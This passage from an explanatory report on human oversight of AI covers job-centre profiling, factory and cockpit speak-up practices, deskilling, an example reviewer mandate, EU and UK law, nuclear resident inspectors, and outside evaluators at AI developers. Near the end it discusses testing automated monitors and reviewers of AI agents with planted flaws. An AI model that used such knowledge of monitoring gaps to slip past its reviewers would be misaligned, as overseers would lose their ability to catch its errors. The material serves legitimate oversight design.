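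Clerks also had little basis for an objection. The law required job centres to offer help appropriate to a person's needs. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found from internal documents that the labour ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second category and 20% in each of the others, targets it later changed to 70% and 15%. A clerk who considered a person's needs was therefore applying a different standard from the one used to design the software.

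A low rate of changes doesn't by itself prove that clerks were deferring to the software. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said it should be changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) attributes clerks' reluctance to overrule the software to policy and working conditions, and describes how some got round it without openly overruling it. A clerk could, for example, choose the answers that would produce the category she wanted.

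A workaround of this kind may help the person at the desk, but it is recorded as the clerk agreeing with the software, so the ministry could not use such cases to find out where its formula was failing. A manager who sees few overrides should therefore ask staff in confidence whether they adjust what they enter.

The scheme ended because of pressure from outside the job centres. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules and published them. The state audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third category. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which personal data the software could use.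 The tribunal did not decide whether the clerks' oversight was adequate. The government abolished the profiling by December 2019.

### Stopping the line and challenging the captain

Car factories and airlines have given junior staff the authority to interrupt, and there is some evidence of the results in both industries. At Toyota's plants, an assembly worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, without first having to prove that anything is wrong. The line stops automatically unless they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station.

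In *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.*, a case study of the company's Kentucky plant, Mishina (1992) reported that an average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that only about one of those pulls stopped the line.

A plant in Fremont, California, suggests that people will use such authority even if they come from a factory with a very different culture. General Motors closed the plant in 1982 after years of poor quality and absenteeism. Two years later it reopened as a joint venture with Toyota, with many of the same workers and Toyota's production system, including the cord. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reported 45 assembly defects per 100 cars at Fremont in 1987, the same as at a Toyota plant in Japan, compared with 135 at a General Motors plant in Massachusetts. But the joint venture also changed training, teamwork and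 job security, so the comparison can't show how much the cord contributed.

An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so a junior pilot who notices a problem usually has to persuade the captain. In December 1978, a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not made the captain understand how urgent it was. Airlines later developed crew resource management, training in which junior staff practise stating concerns clearly and captains practise inviting and answering them.

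The evidence that this training changes behaviour is fairly good. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large improvements in participants' attitudes and behaviour. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001), an earlier review of 58 studies, also found that behaviour generally improved, but could not establish whether the training made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that an effect on safety would be hard to detect.

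*Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker, 1996) found in experiments that people needed practice and feedback to speak up more in teams. Training that addressed only their attitudes made them more favourable to speaking up but did not make them do it more. An employer who merely tells overseers that they are free to object should expect a similar result.

Even with training, many people stay silent. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline and found that they had spoken up only about half the times they had a safety concern. Their reasons included fear of punishment and of damaging their relationship with the captain, much the same fears that kept Polish clerks from changing a category.

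A right to stop the system lets the overseer act without having to win an argument, and it works well where the system can halt safely, as a claims system can. Training people to challenge a superior is more useful where a sudden halt would be dangerous or where the fault lies in a manager's decision. Many overseers need both. The insurer's reviewer could suspend automated decisions about flood damage herself, but she would have to persuade her manager that the insurer's definition of flood damage is unfair.

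### Choosing and training the person

The EDPS says a suitable overseer should try to make the system's decisions fair and prevent undue harm, and should know the field well enough to challenge those decisions. Someone without a background in radiology, for example, may be unable to tell whether a system has misread an MRI scan.

An employer can test expertise more easily than intentions. The EDPS points out that time pressure, cost limits and profit targets shape people's intentions, along with their personal values. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's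 interests ahead of fairness.

An insurer that pays its reviewer a bonus for reducing payouts gives her a reason to overlook wrongly rejected claims. Selecting kinder people would probably not solve this. The insurer should remove the bonus before it questions her character.

The EDPS also says training should cover the system's limits, examples of its failures, how to regain control of a decision, and whether missed problems or false alarms do more harm in the overseer's field. Some decisions, such as whether a comment is offensive, have no objectively correct answer. For those, her employer has to give her criteria, or she can only replace the system's output with her own opinion.

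### Does using AI erode the skill to check it?

Training can give an overseer expertise, but she may lose it if the system does most of the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI tools at the end of 2021 to spot adenomas. The centres then performed some examinations with AI and some without.

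The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma in examinations without AI, comparing the three months before the tools arrived with the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tools arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the tools arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the tools arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

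The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it had stayed the same, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. Inexperience was not the reason, since each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

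However, the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and a heavier workload might have lowered detection. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

The third row of the table adds to the doubt. In randomised trials, AI tools have usually helped doctors find more adenomas, but here doctors with AI found them less often than the same centres had without it a few months earlier. The figures fit two explanations. Busier clinics or different patients may have lowered detection in every examination, or the doctors' own searching may have become worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

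A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and regularly test both groups without it. The colonoscopy result is a reason to watch for a loss of skill, but it doesn't prove that AI causes it.

Research on pilots suggests that when automation does the flying, thinking skills are more at risk than hand skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to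 do worse.

An overseer mostly needs this second type of skill, because she has to keep track of a case and recognise when something doesn't fit. Practising only the mechanical part of the work, such as filling in the claim form by hand, would not maintain the skills she is most likely to lose.

### Practice, rotation and a career in reviewing

Regular work without AI is the most direct remedy for skill loss. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article, argues that organisations should require such work instead of relying on individuals' good intentions. It gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI, may no longer notice what a contract has left out. To keep that ability, she would have to draft some whole contracts herself, because correcting someone else's draft gives her little practice in deciding what belongs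 in one.

The employer also needs to know whether the practice is working, and ordinary results may not show it. The colonoscopy doctors averaged only 34 unaided examinations each after the tools arrived. A drop of six percentage points amounts to about two patients per doctor, too few to tell whether any one doctor had become worse. The employer can learn more by testing people on a set of past cases before the system arrives and on a comparable set every few months afterwards.

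A longer rotation lets the overseer handle cases from start to finish. The insurer's reviewer could spend one week in five in the claims department, speaking to customers and deciding claims without the system. She would also learn about new types of damage or fraud that a reviewer might not recognise from the file. The insurer would need five reviewers to do the work of four, and managers would be tempted to cancel the rotation whenever the queue is long.

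Rotation can maintain existing skills, but newcomers have to acquire them first. A 2026 Business Today column by a partner at the consulting firm KPMG in India points out that credit analysts and claims specialists used to develop judgement through junior work, which is often the first work companies automate. The column proposes hands-on rotations, practice cases with planted errors, and periods in which trainees review cases alongside the AI. It also argues that reviewing attracts few good people because it seems to offer no career progression. Companies could offer qualifications and a path into senior jobs in risk management or product design.

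The column presents no data, but its argument about careers is plausible. A reviewer who hopes to leave as soon as possible has little reason to learn the system's weaknesses. But a career in reviewing could worsen the loss of skill if people spend ten years checking decisions and never make any. Promotion should therefore depend partly on recent unaided work.

### An example of a mandate

A written mandate makes these commitments specific enough for the overseer to rely on. This example is for the insurer's claims reviewer. The figures are invented, and another organisation would have to choose its own.

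**Mandate of the household claims reviewer**

1. The reviewer checks automated decisions to protect customers from wrong ones. Reducing payouts is not part of her job.
2. She answers for the claims she opens, about 107 on a full day. The head of claims answers for all other claims and for the method that selects which ones she sees.
3. Without asking permission, she may change a decision, hold a payment or suspend automated decisions for any type of claim. Staff decide the affected claims by hand during a suspension.
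4. She has at least two minutes for each decision she reviews and may take longer over a difficult one. If she falls behind, the head of claims finds another reviewer or delays payments, and does not ask her to work faster.
5. The engineer on duty answers her within 30 minutes and investigates the cause of any fault she reports. If nobody answers, the hold or suspension stays in place.
6. The head of claims may end a suspension only in writing, with reasons, and then answers for the result. If the reviewer disagrees, she may go directly to the board's risk committee.
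7. She completes the same short record whether she accepts or changes a decision.
8. A stop made in good faith does not affect her pay, appraisal or promotion, even if the system was working correctly. The claims department bears the cost.
9. Each month, she and the head of claims discuss the errors she missed and the correct decisions she changed. If a mistake keeps recurring, the insurer offers training or changes the working conditions that contribute to it. It takes disciplinary action only if she falsifies a record or knowingly ignores evidence.
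10. She decides 15 claims a day with the system switched off and spends one week in five in the claims department. After every system update, she practises on examples of its new errors. The insurer does not cancel this time when the queue is long.
11. The reviewer, the head of claims and the chief executive sign this mandate. It expires after one year, or earlier if the insurer changes what the system decides.

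## Legal duties and independent overseers

The claims reviewer's mandate protects her only as long as the insurer's managers want it to. She has nobody outside the company to turn to if they let it expire or cancel her practice time in a busy month. For some AI systems, the law limits managers' freedom to do this. Outside inspectors, auditors and evaluators can also check whether an organisation keeps its promises.

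### What the provider builds and the deployer staffs

The EU's AI Act divides the oversight of high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. It is usually also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing.

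The hospital's head-CT tool would probably count as a medical device. The insurer's system probably falls outside the high-risk rules, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not household claims. The system's reviewer would have to rely on her mandate.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, sets out the provider's duties. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

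- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system. A hospital, for example, can't suspend a tool promptly if the only person able to do so is on holiday.

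These duties cover many of the overseer's needs identified in earlier sections. But neither article sets a minimum time per decision, a maximum caseload or a catch rate. A court might one day rule that "necessary support" includes enough time. Until then, a deployer that gives its overseer 20 seconds per case can argue that it has complied.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

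A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers make the same mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 30% of false matches, both accept only 9% when their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% when the same lookalikes fool both. The rule also blocks more correct matches, because either reviewer can reject one. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, and their mistakes are again unrelated, 19% of correct matches are rejected.

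The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match is especially dangerous in these fields, since it can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Under Article 26, however, police who use such a system to search recorded material may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on its output.

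### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Act's core requirements stayed the same.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another delay if technical standards are late. It also explains that a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties applying. A buyer can prevent this by writing the duties of Article 14 into the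 contract.

### Adding a person does not lower the risk class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by having an employee approve the system's output. As the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains, the draft classifies a system by its intended purpose, and a person's involvement doesn't change that purpose. High-risk systems are required to have human oversight, so having it can't exempt a system from the category.

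The Act exempts some systems that perform minor tasks in a sensitive area, such as a narrow procedural step or the improvement of work a person has already finished. The draft interprets these exemptions narrowly. A tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description may be exempt, but not if it works out the qualifications itself. In *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) give the example of software that scores applicants' CVs, which can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

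A company also could not call its recruitment software low-risk just because it split the work among several agents, with one reading the CVs, another comparing them and a third only arranging the results. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft treats connected systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person.

The guidelines are not binding. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026. If regulators follow them, companies will have one less reason to appoint an overseer in name only, which was part of Green's objection to oversight policies.

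One exemption still depends on human review. It covers a tool that compares decisions with earlier patterns and is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that automation bias can make such a review worthless. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and no authority checks that decision beforehand. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers claiming the exemption should have to show they have considered automation bias.

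### The unfinished standard

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. But the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management.

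The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft's contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. It also includes clauses on reaction time, overload, cases in which a person can't intervene in real time, the independence of people who check biometric matches, and testing for automation bias.

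Comments on the draft may not change the first edition. In 2025 CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted a temporary fast track for delayed AI standards. If the public consultation on such a draft is positive, they skip the formal vote and address the comments in the next version. An employer that builds its procedures around the first edition should therefore expect to revise them.

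DIN has also published a draft international standard, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It may be useful to organisations outside the EU, but only a harmonised European standard gives providers a presumption of compliance.

### Awareness as a weak duty

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the Act singles out over-reliance, because overseers have other biases too. For example, some people reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing that it is more accurate than a person. The Act also only requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system. Skitka's experiments with flight simulators suggest that a warning may achieve little.

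The duty also falls mainly on the provider, which is the wrong organisation. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, training and office culture, and all of these affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will only add a warning to the manual. They argue that, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. They also think it plausible that deployers share this duty, since overseers can hardly have the "necessary" training and support under Article 26 without help against a bias that the Act names.

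Stronger measures can have side effects. A provider that fears a fine could fill the screen with warnings that the system may be wrong. Overseers would then follow fewer wrong outputs but also reject more correct ones. These false overrides would harm the deployer and the applicants and patients they affect.

Proving a breach would be difficult as well. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias was the cause. Investigators could re-create the oversight process as an experiment, but this would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and the records, for instance to see whether an overseer approved decisions faster than she could have read them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly describes effective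 oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle.

Sometimes people can't agree on what the correct decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's measure. The employer may look at the candidates and consider the result fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, which relies less on such thresholds. With so few candidates, inviting one more woman would have made the two rates equal. An investigator can't show that the overseer wrongly accepted the tool's list until somebody has settled which standard applies.

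Laux and Ruschemeier's main proposal is that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to consider all the relevant biases and update their methods as the evidence changed. Testing each oversight arrangement would provide the best evidence, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubted that standards bodies would demand anything so costly, so they suggested a checklist approved by psychologists as a cheaper alternative. If the final standard keeps its clause on testing and makes the tests compulsory, it will go further than they expected.

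### When human involvement counts in data protection

Data-protection law deals with oversight by protecting the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Because the restriction covers only solely automated decisions, courts need a way to tell whether a human really contributed.

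The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In this case, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan almost every time.

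Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from this judgment that complying with the AI Act doesn't settle whether a decision counts as automated under the GDPR. A bank could train its clerks, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority to override the score, but its decisions may still count as automated if the score largely determines who gets a loan. The bank therefore needs evidence of what its clerks contribute, such as cases where they considered other facts and departed from the score.

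Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations that specify which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

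The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explained meaningful involvement in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the Act. Reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation rather than routinely approve it, and they should take other relevant factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to reject the recommendation.

| Law | The test | What follows if human involvement falls short |
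|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Can a competent person understand, override and stop the system? | The provider or deployer has breached its duties |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Does the decision draw strongly on the automated result? | The decision counts as automated and needs a contract, a law or consent to justify it |
| UK Act of 2025 | Did a person have meaningful involvement in taking the decision? | The person affected must be able to learn of the decision, contest it and have a human intervene |

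The consequences are milder in the UK, where organisations may now make most automated decisions if they provide these safeguards, although stricter rules apply to sensitive information such as health data. A British employer therefore gains less from pretending that a clerk made the decision. But a person may not review an application carefully until the applicant complains.

### Building distrust into the job

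All of these laws rely mainly on organisations to oversee their own systems. In his work on institutionalised distrust, Laux explains that this may not be enough because overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He argues that institutions should plan for these problems instead of assuming a well-chosen person will do the job well, and he draws six principles from democratic government.

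The three principles mentioned earlier require an overseer to explain her decisions, serve for a limited time and share important decisions with others. The other three are limited powers, accountability that people can enforce before a court or similar body, and transparency. Laux derives all six from political theory and hasn't tested whether they help overseers catch errors.

An organisation can apply most of the principles internally. The insurer's mandate, for example, expires after a year and lets the reviewer appeal to the board's risk committee. But everyone she can appeal to works for the insurer or sits on its board. If the company as a whole would lose money by admitting a fault, each of them may have a reason to ignore it.

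The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that developers following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. This separates those who take risks from those who check them, but here too all of the roles are internal.

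An outside overseer can be blunt without risking a promotion, and can tell people outside the organisation what she has found. But she usually knows less than an insider about how the work is done, and staff may hide things from her. Stationing her permanently inside the organisation can reduce these problems.

### Inspectors who work inside the plant

American nuclear power plants have had such overseers for decades. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended a new programme of resident inspectors to every operating plant. The NRC normally stations at least two inspectors at each site. They work there full time, attend meetings, walk through the control room, read maintenance records and watch tests. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit for longer inspections.

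NRC rules require a plant's operator to give inspectors an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless she asks them to. She can therefore see how people work when they aren't expecting a visitor, which an annual audit seldom shows.

The NRC appoints the inspectors and pays their salaries. Federal law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from fees, most of which come from the companies it regulates. But an operator can't choose its inspector or refuse to pay because it dislikes her report.

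An inspector who spends years with the same colleagues may start to see the plant as they do. The NRC's long-standing policy limits an inspector's assignment at one site to seven years. Moving inspectors more often would better protect their independence but lose more of their knowledge of the plant. If a site has two inspectors on different schedules, one can leave while the other still knows the site.

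A resident inspector who sees a danger at a nuclear plant reports it to the operator and to her superiors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a shutdown. She has no authority to run the plant herself. This protects the plant from a hasty order by one person, but it also means that the effect of her warning depends on how the agency responds.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio showed both limits. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year because they suspected cracks around the openings in the reactor's lid. The operator wanted to keep the plant running, and the NRC let it do so until mid-February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The NRC's own inspector general later concluded that a wish to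 spare the operator the cost of an earlier shutdown had strongly influenced the delay.

Resident inspectors were at the plant while the acid was doing this damage, but their presence did not ensure that anyone pursued the early signs. The agency then gave too much weight to the operator's finances. An inspector with full access can still fail, so the agency that employs her needs oversight too. In this case, an inspector general was able to investigate the agency and report publicly.

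### Outside evaluators at AI developers

Some AI developers have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

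Seventeen days later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

These promises look less like resident inspection once one asks who controls the arrangement.

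| Overseer | Who appoints them | Who pays | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspector | The NRC | Plant operators, through compulsory fees | The whole plant, without notice | Nothing alone, but the NRC can order a shutdown |
| Embedded evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI | No public body; the developer decides whom to admit | No compulsory fee; whoever agrees to fund the work | What the developer agrees to show | Nothing by law; only what a contract allows |
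| External auditor under the White House accord | No public body; the company decides whom to engage | No compulsory fee; normally the company it audits | What the company agrees to show | Nothing by law |
| Employee who reports a danger | Nobody | The employer pays her wages | What her job lets her see | Nothing alone, but a regulator may act on her report |

An embedded evaluator could still be very useful. She might see a dangerous test result months before the public does, and a developer that invited her would be embarrassed to ignore her. But the developer can narrow her access or end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which is when an outside view would be most valuable.

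A developer that wants its promise to be credible could give up some of that control. An independent body could choose the evaluators, and developers could pay into a common fund. A contract could guarantee the evaluators access for two years, including to failed tests and unreleased models. If the evaluators object to a release, the contract could also require the developer to delay it for a fixed period, say two weeks, and to publish its reasons if it then goes ahead.

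### Audits that a company cannot decline

Illinois has gone further than the voluntary promises by passing an audit law for AI developers. A legal duty is harder to drop than a promise, but it doesn't by itself make the auditor independent. In most fields, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the contract after a critical report.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in India that shows how much this can matter. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and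 had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers made all the changes at once, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. AI audits are also harder to repeat than smoke measurements because they involve more judgement. Even so, anyone assessing an audit law should look first at who chooses the auditor, where the auditor's pay comes from, and whether someone repeats part of the work.

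An auditor who sees only the developer's written safety policy can confirm that the policy exists but not that staff follow it. For that, she needs test results, incident reports and private conversations with employees. If her report goes only to the developer, a serious finding may change nothing, so a regulator also needs to receive it and have the power to act.

### Protecting people who speak up

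Employees often know about a danger before any auditor does, but they risk more by reporting it. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from these terms.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Engineers in other departments and embedded evaluators who work for another organization may have to rely on general employment law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the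 person who reports regular updates.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including contractors and people who work for suppliers. Since August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. However, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to recruitment tools, so an employee who reports today that nobody properly oversees such a tool is not reporting a breach of those articles, although the employer may be breaking data-protection or discrimination law.

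Whistleblower protection costs little and can expose things that a company would never show an inspector. But it works poorly as the main form of oversight, because it depends on a frightened person deciding to act. Employees who would never write to a regulator may still answer an inspector's routine questions honestly.

### Capture, secrecy and cost

Critics of independent oversight can point out that independence tends to fade. People who can evaluate advanced AI are scarce, and many have worked for the developers or hope to. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at the company next year has a reason to soften criticism of it. A waiting period before evaluators may join a developer would help, but it would also discourage good candidates unless the pay made up for it. Rotating evaluators would cost less, but a small field may not have enough people to do so.

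A developer has good reasons to protect its models, since a thief could misuse them and each person given access is another target for thieves. It can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on its premises and computers. But confidentiality agreements can stop an evaluator from warning anyone about a danger, and outsiders can't tell whether her silence means she found no problems. The agreement should therefore let her report a serious danger to a public authority without the developer's permission. The developer could ask to remove details that would help an attacker from published reports, with someone independent deciding whether each removal is justified.

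Evaluators' salaries are a minor problem for the largest developers. Ten evaluators at £300,000 each would cost £3 million a year, which is little for a company with revenue in the billions. Delay costs more, because a company that waits two weeks for an evaluation may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. This is a reason to apply the same rule to every large developer, as the NRC does with nuclear plants.

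A hospital or a mid-sized insurer can't afford a resident inspector for each AI system, but it could exchange reviewers with similar organisations at much lower cost. A radiologist from another hospital would need five hours a month to check 50 of the head-CT tool's scans at six minutes each. Two hospitals that review each other may tacitly agree to be lenient, so it would be better for the first to review the second, the second a third, and the third the first.

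An outside overseer may also make insiders less careful. Staff who know an inspector is coming may leave problems for her to find, just as two overseers may each leave responsibility to the other. The contract or law that brings her in should state that the organisation remains responsible for its system.

AI evaluators also lack the agreed limits that nuclear inspectors rely on. A plant's licence limits temperature and pressure and specifies which equipment must be working, so an inspector can show that the operator has broken a specific rule. An evaluator who finds that a model can help break into computer networks may have no agreed limit to compare this finding with, so the developer can accept her measurements and still maintain that the risk is tolerable. To prevent this, the developer or lawmakers must decide before the tests which results will delay a release.

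## Testing whether the overseer catches errors

The most direct way to measure the share of errors an overseer catches is to give her work in which the organisation already knows where the errors are. Evaluators and managers who want to know how well she does her job usually get her name, a training certificate and her approval rate, none of which shows how many errors she catches.

### What the usual evidence leaves out

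An overseer can pass a checklist audit and still catch no errors. The auditor might confirm that someone has told her about automation bias, that she has received adequate training and that she has a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, which gives these examples, warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation can always justify its choice afterwards as the best possible one.

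Speed and confidence are also poor evidence that an overseer catches errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions for people checking the agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident with the display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

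AI developers have the same gap. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have begun testing their automated monitors with planted flaws, but that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the staff who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with swapped approval prompts tested paid users of its coding agent, whose job differs from that of these reviewers.

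### One approval rate, two overseers

Suppose two systems each make 1,000 decisions, and each has an overseer who overrides 30 of them. Both overseers have a 97% approval rate, even though the first reads the cases and the second rejects about one in 33 at random so that she appears to be working.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 32 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 28 | 3 |
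| Correct decisions overridden | 2 | 27 |
| Catch rate | 88% | 3% |
| False-override rate | 0.2% | 3% |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 97 |

The second overseer's catch rate equals her false-override rate, as it would if she were guessing. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling real signs of trouble from harmless ones. By that standard, it is hard to judge an overseer from either rate alone.

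If the organisation knows the system's error rate, the override rate sets a maximum for the share of errors the overseer caught. An overseer who overrides 30 decisions can't have caught more than 30 of 100 errors. In the extreme case, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, an operator who never overrides a machine with known errors is not reviewing it. But the override rate sets no minimum, since every override could be a mistake. The maximum is also of little use for the first system, where 30 overrides could mean a catch rate anywhere from 0% to 94%.

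### A test with planted errors

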